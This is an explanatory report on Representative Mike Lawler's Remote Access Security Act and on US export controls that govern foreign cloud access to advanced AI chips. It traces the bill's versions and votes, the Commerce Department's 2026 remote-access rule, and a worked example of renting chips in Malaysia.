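# Representative Mike Lawler and export controls on cloud access to AI chips

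## Lawler's route to Congress and the gap in US chip controls, to early 2024

Mike Lawler is a Republican who has represented New York's 17th congressional district, in the suburbs north of New York City, since January 2023. He sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the US government require a licence before a foreign customer uses an American AI chip over a network. When Lawler introduced it in 2024, US rules limited the shipment of advanced chips to China but left Chinese companies largely free to rent the same chips in data centres outside China. The House passed the bill that year and a new version in January 2026, but neither has become law. Lawler lost his seat in the November 2026 election and leaves Congress in January 2027.

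Congressman Mike Lawler came to chip controls from party politics rather than technology. His office says he earned a degree in accounting and finance from Manhattan College, served as executive director of the New York State Republican Party, and founded a government affairs and public relations firm. In 2020 he beat the Democratic incumbent, Ellen Jaffee, for a seat in the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, where he served one two-year term. In 2022 he won a seat in Congress by narrowly defeating Sean Patrick Maloney, who was then running the House Democrats' national campaign committee.

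Congressman Mike Lawler's office announced his seat on the Financial Services Committee on 12 January 2023 and his seat on Foreign Affairs five days later. House rules have assigned export controls to Foreign Affairs since at least the 110th Congress (2007–08), and the committee's *Jurisdiction* statement covers the licensing of "dual-use" equipment and technology, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. Much of Lawler's own work on the committee concerned the Middle East, whose subcommittee he later chaired, and chips were a smaller part of it.

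### Export law and the chip rules

Lawler set out to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defence policy law. One motive for the act, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, was to give the existing Export Administration Regulations (EAR) a permanent statutory basis. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR and, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) explains, chairs a process that includes the Defense, State and Energy departments.

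Whether an item needs a licence under the EAR can depend on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. The rules apply only when an item is exported from the United States, "reexported" from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), they cover US-origin items wherever they are, along with some foreign goods made with American content or technology. An Nvidia chip in Kuala Lumpur therefore stays under American jurisdiction, but the EAR did much less to regulate someone in Shanghai using that chip remotely.

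On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used these powers to control advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the processors that AI developers most wanted. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, and cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to the A800 and H800 by judging chips on their total processing performance and their performance density, which is performance relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed a second set of chips for China, including the H20.

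The 2023 rule also covered Chinese cloud providers, which could have bought controlled chips for data centres outside China and used them to serve customers at home. BIS now required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, or in any other country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024), a Georgetown University think tank, considered these overseas data centres the most worrying channel and thought the new restriction would probably work. Providers headquartered in the US or other countries not under embargo could still serve Chinese customers. Baker McKenzie (2023) listed access to cloud computing for AI development among the topics that the October rules had not fully addressed and on which BIS was seeking comments.

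### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

The industry calls this kind of rental infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A customer hires hardware in a provider's data centre by the hour, uploads a program and data, and downloads the output once the chips have run the program. The chips stay in the data centre, so no controlled hardware crosses a border during the rental.

BIS first set out its view in an advisory opinion, a letter to a company that had asked in October 2008 how the rules applied to the sale of computing capacity over the internet. On 13 January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the service fell outside the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The rules would cover any controlled software or unpublished technical instructions the provider also sent the customer, but not the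 computing itself.

The same letter considered the output a customer receives. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to decide that an item leaves the country, and that authority belongs to a party who draws the main benefit from the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer, not the provider, draws the main benefit from the output, so the provider was not the exporter. A customer abroad could not be the exporter either, because an exporter must be in the United States. In the ordinary case, then, the output had no exporter. BIS added that a provider need not ask about its customers' nationality.

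There was an exception for weapons. Americans needed a licence for any service, including cloud computing, if they knew it would directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not ignore strong signs of such work, though it had no general duty to check for them.

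The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already familiar with the idea of remote use. One licence exception for exported computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using those machines, whether in person or "computationally". Given the technology of 2009, BIS found this bar unworkable for clouds and decided that it did not apply where a job might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. The case is rather different when a customer reserves a thousand identified AI chips for three months, because the chips running the job are known.

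Two more opinions extended the reasoning. The first is dated 11 January 2011 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions* list. Latham & Watkins explain that a provider needs no export licence for foreign IT staff who can see controlled data on its network, because it does not export its customers' data. The second, the Bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dated 13 November, held that a foreign customer who uses a program on an American server without downloading it receives no export of software. This applied even to foreign government customers and some restricted encryption products.

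These letters addressed particular facts and were signed by the director of a BIS division. Latham & Watkins stresses that they were not meant as a full set of rules for the cloud, but the industry came to rely on them. The export lawyer Wise (2026) writes that cloud companies have based their compliance work for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. Any change to that understanding would affect far more than AI chips.

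On CSET's reading of the rules, BIS could have restricted cloud access only in part without Congress. It could have widened the provisions on "US persons", which restrict what American citizens, residents and companies may support, wherever they are. In early 2024 those provisions covered weapons of mass destruction, advanced chip production in China and the equipment for it. BIS could have added either Chinese use of advanced chips through the cloud, or cloud services to named military and blacklisted customers. Neither addition would have covered a foreign provider that involved no US persons in the sale.

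### A thousand chips in Malaysia

Suppose that in early 2024 a Chinese AI company wants 1,000 H100s. It cannot buy them without a licence. Instead it rents 1,000 from a Malaysian-owned data centre for 90 days, around the clock:

1,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 2,160,000 chip-hours

At an assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour, the company pays $4.32 million. Each additional dollar per chip-hour adds $2.16 million, so at $4 it pays $8.64 million. At either rate, the company owns only the trained model at the end.

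| Step | Who provides what to whom | Position under the EAR in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supplier ships 1,000 chips to the Malaysian operator | An export or reexport, but one that needs no licence for this destination and this buyer |
| 2 | The Chinese company sends its own code and data to Malaysia | No American item moves |
| 3 | The operator runs the job for 90 days | A service; the chips stay where they are |
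| 4 | The Chinese company downloads the trained model | The customer takes its own output; on the 2009 reasoning, the operator is not the exporter |

The only controlled items that cross a border are the chips, at step 1, and the party that receives them is the Malaysian operator. BIS can examine that sale. But Malaysia joined the list of destinations that need a licence for these chips only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the operator's head office is not in an embargoed country. By the time the Chinese customer appears, at step 2, the regulated transaction is over. (The same rule of November 2026 also contains claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster call contestable.)

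Putting the chips in Virginia would have made the customer's position easier still, because even the first step would then involve no export and the 2009 letter would apply almost word for word. An American operator would have to consider the US-persons rules, but those rules did not cover training a commercial language model.

The law treats smuggling differently. If the Malaysian operator had flown the same chips to Shenzhen without a licence, it would have made an illegal reexport. The Congressional Research Service describes a clear violation involving chip-design tools. The American company Cadence sold them between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had blacklisted in 2015, and pleaded guilty in July 2025. In that case a controlled product went to a forbidden recipient, whereas in the Malaysian example the forbidden recipient uses the chips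 but never receives them. DeepSeek's H800s fit neither category, because Nvidia had designed that chip to fall below the 2022 limits.

It is hard to say how much renting went on by early 2024. In comments sent to BIS on 17 January 2024, CSET found only limited public evidence that companies in China were training frontier models, the most capable of their day, on foreign clouds. It offered reasons why they might not. Chinese law requires a security review before certain data can leave the country, companies with military ties would be unlikely to trust a foreign host, and the chips still available in China were not yet far behind. CSET expected those chips to fall further behind Nvidia's newer products, which would make renting abroad more attractive.

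The evidence is thin, but a large rental business could have left few public traces because the EAR did not require providers to ask who their customers were. CSET saw value in making providers report Chinese use of controlled chips but advised against restricting that use. It feared that restrictions would drive customers to foreign rivals (the Indian company Yotta had ordered 16,000 H100s for delivery by July 2024), enlarge the market for Chinese-made chips and leave Washington knowing less about Chinese AI work. It thought that the benefits and drawbacks of a control would both be small for the time being.

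### The proposal to verify foreign customers

On 29 January 2024, twelve days after CSET's comments, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to identify cloud customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the rule would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run "customer identification programs", much as other industries already did. It also covered foreign customers who train large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. ITPro's *US proposes new 'know-your-customer' restrictions on cloud providers* reported that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told Reuters that competition from China was a particular focus.

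The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) placed the new duties outside the export controls, in a separate part of the Commerce Department's regulations, and based them on a January 2021 presidential order about malicious cyber activity. The proposal would have let the department cut off malicious cyber actors, but a Chinese company that gave its true name and trained an ordinary commercial model could have kept renting. The independent Malaysian operator in the example would have had no customers to report.

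BIS took comments until 29 April 2024. The rule was still a proposal in the copy that AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* entry summarises, collected in March 2025. By then, the executive order behind the proposal's AI-training provisions had been repealed. President Biden had signed the order in October 2023, and Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) dates its repeal to January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office.

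## The Remote Access Security Act in the House, 2024 to January 2026

Lawler introduced the first version of the bill, H.R. 8152, on 29 April 2024, the day comments closed on the Commerce Department's proposal to identify foreign cloud customers. Its original cosponsors were Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, and two Democrats, Jasmine Crockett of Texas and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2024). This version defined remote access broadly, as any foreign person's access, over a network and from a different location, to any item under US jurisdiction, plus any other form of access that Commerce chose to add by regulation.

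The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by unanimous consent on 16 May 2024, according to the legislative tracker Open States. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024), put the bill's cost at about $8 million through 2029.

The sponsors then narrowed the draft. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, told the House that they had used comments from the Biden administration to "appropriately scope the bill". The new text covered only items on the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that names specific controlled products, and only uses that "may pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Its examples were using a quantum computer for cyberattacks, using hacking tools, and training an AI model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, could automate cyberattacks, or could escape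 human control by deception. The AI examples match the definition of a dangerous model in President Biden's October 2023 order almost word for word.

The House passed this version by voice vote on 9 September 2024 under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. According to Akin's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), it was part of a package of China bills led by Speaker Mike Johnson. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), Lawler said that once the bill became law "all exports of chips, including through the cloud, will be prohibited". That was wrong, since the bill only allowed the government to impose controls. Meeks was more careful and said that Chinese use of American chips through the cloud "could" be one way around the rules.

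The Senate received the bill the next day and sent it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2024). Caixin reported that it died there without a vote when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

### The diffusion rule and the May 2025 guidance

Commerce meanwhile tried to address part of the problem with its existing powers. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, with exemptions for close allies and quotas for most others. The rule would have affected the cloud mainly through the buyers of chips, because large data-centre operators would have had to accept security conditions in return for easier access to chips.

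The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are what a customer takes home after renting chips to train one. But this control applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese company in the earlier example, which rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for 90 days, would have stayed well below that. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usual for training, so the upper limit is:

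1,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 8 per cent of the threshold.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, complained in January 2026 that the administration had not replaced the rule with a new framework, and that no "clear or consistent safeguards" protected American chips from remote use by adversaries.

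Guidance that BIS issued in May 2025 provided a partial safeguard. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS warned companies that giving others access to advanced chips for AI training could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other embargoed countries. Such access could therefore require a licence under the EAR's end-use controls, which depend on what an item will be used for. A provider had reason to worry if it knew its customer was training a model for Chinese military intelligence, but much less reason if it rented chips to a Chinese company for an ordinary commercial chatbot. Amo's complaint was therefore fair about commercial training but too broad about military work.

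### Reintroduction and the 51–0 vote

Lawler reintroduced the bill as H.R. 2683 on 7 April 2025. Crockett and McCormick signed on again, and U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) also lists Republicans John Moolenaar and Bill Huizenga and Democrat Sydney Kamlager-Dove as cosponsors. Moolenaar chaired the House select committee on China. The bill eventually had 8 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors, according to *Remote Access Security Act of 2025*, a page from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service.

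The new bill restored the broad definition of April 2024 and dropped the "serious risk" test that the House had passed in September. The committee took it up two days later, and Lawler offered a substitute text to meet Democratic concerns. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Markup of Various Measures* (2025), Meeks says he obtained requirements that any new regulation have a national security justification and that Commerce consult Congress. Brian Mast of Florida, the committee's chairman, said the substitute also reassured innocent companies that they would not be liable if someone hacked them. Lawler said BIS had helped write the bill.

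The committee voted 51–0 on 9 April 2025 to send H.R. 2683, as amended by this substitute, to the House. The 51–0 vote that Lawler and others often cited in 2026 was on this version.

Lawler next tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The proposed text, dated 2 September 2025, appears in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The committee decides which amendments the full House may consider. The bill did not become law this way, and in January 2026 Lawler brought it to the floor on its own.

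### What the bill would change

The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it in January 2026, consists mostly of small insertions into ECRA. The bill adds remote access where the 2018 act covers exporting, reexporting or transferring an item. Its effect depends mainly on five provisions.

The bill first defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network, to an item under ECRA's jurisdiction, from a place other than where the item is. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The text names no country, though, and does not mention AI chips. It could apply to software used online as well as to rented hardware, and Baker McKenzie's summary mentions both.

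Access counts as "remote access" only if the Secretary of Commerce also determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Without that finding, none of the bill's other clauses apply to a foreign customer's use of an American chip over the internet. Baker McKenzie concluded that the bill might therefore not cover some cloud services.

The third provision adds remote access to the activities that ECRA places under the President's control and authorises regulation of that access. Commerce could then use its existing export tools, including lists of items, lists of restricted users and licences.

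The licensing and penalty clauses cover the company that supplies the access as well as the customer. Lawler's first draft in 2024 mentioned providing access once, the version the House passed that September mentioned it twice, and the January 2026 text mentions it nine times. Covering suppliers matters because Commerce can find and punish a cloud company far more easily than a customer in China. A company that broke a remote-access rule could face ECRA's existing penalties and could lose permission to export or to provide remote access in future.

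The bill would also require Commerce to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees informed of planned remote-access rules. Commerce would have to explain the security risk and how each rule would address that risk and might affect the US economy, in a classified setting if necessary. The bill states that Commerce does not need the committees' approval.

The hardest part of the January 2026 text to interpret is its coverage of access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Earlier versions contained no such words and, on their face, would have covered access that a provider had taken every reasonable care to prevent. Negligence is a low standard, but requiring it gives a careful provider a defence, which fits Mast's remark about companies that suffer a hack. Grammatically, however, the words describe the foreign person's access, and a hacker's access is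 always purposeful. Mast's reading works only if the fault is the provider's, and Commerce would probably have to make that clear in its rules.

Another sentence prevents the word "negligent" from weakening the standard for crimes. Prosecutors must still prove a wilful violation under section 1760 of ECRA, so a careless cloud company could face a civil penalty but not a criminal conviction.

| | As introduced, April 2024 and April 2025 | Passed by the House, September 2024 | Passed by the House, January 2026 |
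|---|---|---|---|
| Items covered | Any under US jurisdiction | Those on the Commerce Control List | Any under ECRA's jurisdiction |
| Risk test | None | Use "may pose a serious risk" | The Secretary determines that use "could pose a serious risk" |
| Examples of dangerous uses | None | AI models, quantum computers, hacking tools | None |
| Fault | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | At least negligence |
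| Standard for crimes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Expressly unchanged |
| Duty to consult Congress | None | None | Yes |

The important changes to the text all came before the autumn of 2025. The September 2025 amendment had the same definition, fault wording and clause on crimes as the January 2026 bill. So did the text Lawler offered for the next year's NDAA, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (17 June 2026).

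The later text gives Commerce more discretion than the 2024 version. The department could control access to items that are not on the control list, and it has no list of examples to guide it. But the Secretary must make a finding, and the department must explain itself to Congress. The 2024 version gave part of this role to the President, who would have decided which items warranted controls on access.

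None of these versions bans anything by itself. A prohibition would take effect only after Commerce had made its finding and written a rule. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), published on the morning of the vote, nevertheless described the measure as prohibiting foreign entities from using controlled items remotely without a licence. The bill sets no deadline for the finding or the rule, so an administration that did not want to restrict cloud access could sign it and add no restrictions.

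### The thousand chips under the bill

The bill would not immediately change anything for the Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. But if Commerce then found that Chinese companies' use of such chips could pose a serious risk, and wrote a rule requiring a licence for it, the Malaysian operator would need one before starting the 90-day job. Commerce could refuse the licence or grant it on conditions such as identity checks or a limit on the number of chips. Baumgartner gave almost the same example in the House, saying that if a Chinese firm wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre, Commerce "can require a license".

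The rule could apply to a provider with no American owners, staff or offices, because the chips are under US jurisdiction. This would be the bill's main addition to the powers Commerce had in 2024, when the rules on "US persons" could not reach such a provider. The rule could also cover chips in Virginia, because the bill would remove the need for an export. Under the 2009 BIS opinion, an American provider renting out computing power was not exporting anything.

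Much would remain lawful. If the rule covered only companies based in China, an Indian or British company could still rent the same 1,000 chips. The Chinese company could rent Chinese-made processors that contained no controlled American technology. It might also send its engineers to Malaysia to run the job inside the data centre, since the definition requires access from "a location other than where the item is physically located". It is unclear whether "location" means the building, the city or the country, and Commerce would need to define the term if it wanted to stop companies from flying in staff and data.

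Enforcement would be harder than writing the rule. The operator might not know that a customer registered in Singapore was buying for a Chinese parent, and American officials cannot inspect a Malaysian data centre as easily as one in Virginia. A negligence standard would give the operator a reason to check, but Commerce would again have to decide how much checking is enough.

### Lawler's argument and the January 2026 vote

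Lawler's case for the bill changed little between 2024 and 2026. He argued that Congress had restricted exports to keep sensitive technology from China, but cloud services let Chinese companies use the same technology anyway. "Our export controls are only as strong as the weakest link," he said in his office's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously* (2025), and he repeated the line on the House floor in January 2026. By then he described the bill more accurately than in 2024, as giving Commerce the authority to regulate. His office's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) still credited the bill with closing the loophole, though that would depend on Commerce.

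The argument is strong where renting and owning serve the same purpose. A company that wants to train one model may not care who owns the chips, so a ban on sales does little to stop it if it can rent as many as it needs. Huizenga argued in the floor debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The argument is weaker on the size of the problem. Lawler said that companies aligned with the Chinese Communist Party were exploiting the gap, but he didn't estimate how much computing they rented or say what they did with it. Meeks gave the committee somewhat better evidence, a 2023 *Financial Times* report that some Chinese AI companies were using cloud providers to reach high-end American chips. This shows the practice existed, which is enough to justify a power to regulate it, but not to show how strictly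 Commerce should use that power.

Nobody spoke against the bill on 12 January 2026, but the Democrats who supported it were openly critical of the administration. Amo accused President Trump of loosening controls on chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and said that the bill "demands that the administration act". The bill does not require the administration to act, and Democrats supported it even though they did not trust the administration to use the new authority.

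The House again used suspension of the rules, but this time Lawler asked for a recorded vote. The bill needed 261 votes and passed 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting. Democrats supported it 202 to 0 and Republicans 167 to 22, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026).

The Congressional Record (2026) lists the 22 opponents: Aaron Bean, Andy Biggs, Sheri Biggs, Lauren Boebert, Josh Brecheen, Tim Burchett, Eric Burlison, Michael Cloud, Andrew Clyde, Eli Crane, Paul Gosar, Mark Harris, Diana Harshbarger, Clay Higgins, Thomas Massie, Mary Miller, Barry Moore, Ralph Norman, Scott Perry, Chip Roy, Keith Self and Greg Steube. Brecheen switched his vote from yes to no. Two other Republicans, Bob Onder and Brad Knott, switched from no to yes.

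None of the 22 took part in the debate, so their reasons are largely guesswork. Sheri Biggs, Burchett, Perry and Self sat on the Foreign Affairs Committee when it approved the bill. The committee had 52 members and 51 voted yes, so at least three of these four had supported the bill nine months earlier. Minutes after the House vote, 20 of the 22 also voted against the next bill, which was to extend a trade programme for African countries. Some of them may have been reluctant to pass any bill under the fast procedure, but that would not explain the votes of Bean and Moore, who supported the Africa bill.

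## Supporters, critics, the Senate and the Commerce rule, 2026

The House passed Lawler's bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, where the previous version had died in committee. Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, argued that American chips in data centres outside China were fuelling the Communist Party's AI ambitions. In a statement reproduced by Latham & Watkins, he said the bill would put cloud computing under export law "just like physical chips".

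FDD Action, an advocacy group linked to the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed the bill on 25 June 2026. The group's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) argues that Chinese-controlled organisations had already trained and run AI models on American chips through the cloud, and that BIS had no authority to require a licence for it. The group thought closing the gap would take a ban on such access, identity checks by cloud providers and clear enforcement powers. The bill contains only the enforcement powers, yet FDD Action wrote that under it foreign adversaries "can no longer reach" the technology, the same mistake Lawler made in 2024.

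By the autumn, supporters had better evidence that the rental business was large. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports for the Associated Press that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Not all of those chips necessarily served Chinese customers, and US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting some to China, which existing law already prohibits. Still, the reported deals suggest a much larger business than CSET had found evidence of in January 2024.

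### Objections and replies

Lawyers and policy analysts raised the most specific objections. One was that the bill could reach beyond chips, because its word "item" covers everything under US export jurisdiction. Commerce could therefore require a licence for a design program that a foreign customer uses through a web browser, a kind of use that BIS had put outside its rules in 2014. Latham & Watkins points out that Commerce could instead regulate only a few items, users or uses. Commerce's November 2026 rule covers only advanced chips and closely related products, which suggests that the department would be selective. But a later administration could go much further if it found a serious risk.

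Cloud companies would also have to identify their customers. Wise expected them to need more thorough background checks, proof of identity and records of individual transactions. Latham & Watkins suggested screening customers by location and logging their activity, and warned users that they might lose access to a cloud service while a licence application was pending. The best reply is that part of this work is coming anyway, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, already makes checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of some chip licences. This overlap helps large operators that have built such checks more than small providers that have never applied for a licence.

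The bill largely addresses CSET's earlier warning that restrictions would send Chinese customers to foreign providers, because those providers could also need a licence for American chips. It doesn't address CSET's concern that Chinese companies would buy more Chinese-made chips.

The hardest objection to answer is that a rented chip is easier to control than a sold one, because a provider can cut off a customer within minutes but nobody can recall a chip from Shenzhen. CSET also feared that restrictions would leave Washington knowing less about Chinese AI work. However, a provider learns little if it never asks who the customer is, and cutting off customers achieves little once they have downloaded the trained model. Commerce could preserve the advantage of renting by granting licences on condition that the provider identifies the customer and reports what the customer does. If Commerce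 refused nearly all licences, CSET's fear would be justified.

In June 2026, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a milder approach, the Cloud Security Act. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) described the bill before it had a title. The bill would make American cloud companies verify their users' identity and determine whether certain foreign organisations were training AI models in US data centres. Reporting suspected misuse appears to be voluntary, since Gottheimer said the bill gave companies the "legal clarity they need" to report it.

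A provider in Virginia would therefore have to identify the Chinese company that wanted 1,000 chips, but could apparently go on serving it. The Malaysian operator in the earlier example would have no duties. Lawler's bill would let Commerce stop both rentals but would not require it to. The two bills would work well together, since a licensing system depends on providers knowing their customers.

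### The Senate and the defence bill

Senators Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025, a month before the House vote. (McCormick is not the Rich McCormick who cosponsored the House bill.) Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, joined them. The Senate sent the bill to the Banking Committee, and it was still there in March 2026, when the law firm Latham & Watkins gave it "a fair chance" of eventually becoming law.

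The Senate text differs from the one the House passed. Its examples of targeted access are training AI models that could help someone design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction, or that could carry out offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. The surveillance example is broader than anything in the House's 2024 list, though that list also included quantum computers. If the Senate passed its own version, the two chambers would have to settle these differences before the bill could go to the President.

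Lawler's June 2026 amendment to the fiscal year 2027 defence bill (NDAA) offered a way to bypass the Banking Committee. It first had to clear the House Rules Committee, which by 30 June was blocking other members' proposals (Picon, 2026, *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*). The House passed the defence bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July. According to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), it authorised about $1.15 trillion in spending and included a ban on Pentagon purchases of certain Chinese-made semiconductors.

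It is unclear whether the defence bill passed by the House also included Lawler's text. In November, Tang mentioned only that Lawler's separate bill had passed the House. This is weak evidence that the amendment failed, because a reporter describing the legislation's status would probably have mentioned a second version in the defence bill.

The House and Senate had not finished the NDAA by mid-November. In October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House-passed text with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass the bill without provisions that would harm the AI chip industry. Negotiators could in principle still add Lawler's bill, but it was competing with other senators' proposals for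 Congress to review licences for chip sales to China, for Commerce to track chips after export, and for allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

### The Commerce Department's own rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before the Senate did. Reports differ on the date of its remote-access rule, partly because the press release, filing and publication have different dates. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated Sunday 15 November. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on Monday 16 November. Tang wrote that the rule took effect immediately, but Morrison Foerster confirms that it took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. It is an "interim final" rule, so it binds companies while BIS accepts public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

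The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds an end-use control to the EAR as section 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The control depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based, so the data centre could be in Malaysia or Norway. Johnson wrongly describes the rule as restricting data centres located in the embargoed countries.

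"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS has used for chips since October 2023. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. The rule adds up the TPP of all the chips that serve the customers in question. It also counts "linked" data centres together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and work as one. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between two connected buildings.

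The control also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that had such customers before 19 November must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat. So a Chinese shopping company could keep renting chips to rank products, but would need to be careful about using those chips to train a chatbot.

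BIS calls the November rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It builds on the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, applying the same idea to chips that Chinese companies rent. Some companies had wondered whether the 2023 requirement still applied after the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the AI diffusion rule. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

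A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted to China or other restricted destinations. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement. An American cloud company can ship chips to its own data centre in Singapore without a licence unless it knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

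BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on the weights of powerful models.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of BIS, according to BIS's press release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen that happen before. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of acting too late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Lawler wanted his bill to give more discretion to Commerce, the department that the administration had just bypassed.

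### The thousand chips under the rule

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the Chinese company's 1,000 chips exceed the limit by almost a third:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

1,000 chips × 15,824 = 15,824,000 TPP

If the Malaysian operator doesn't yet have the chips, its supplier now needs a licence simply because they are going to Malaysia. The American exemption does not apply because the operator is Malaysian-owned. A supplier that knows about the Chinese customer also needs a licence under the end-use control. If the chips are already in Malaysia, the operator must get a licence before it starts the job.

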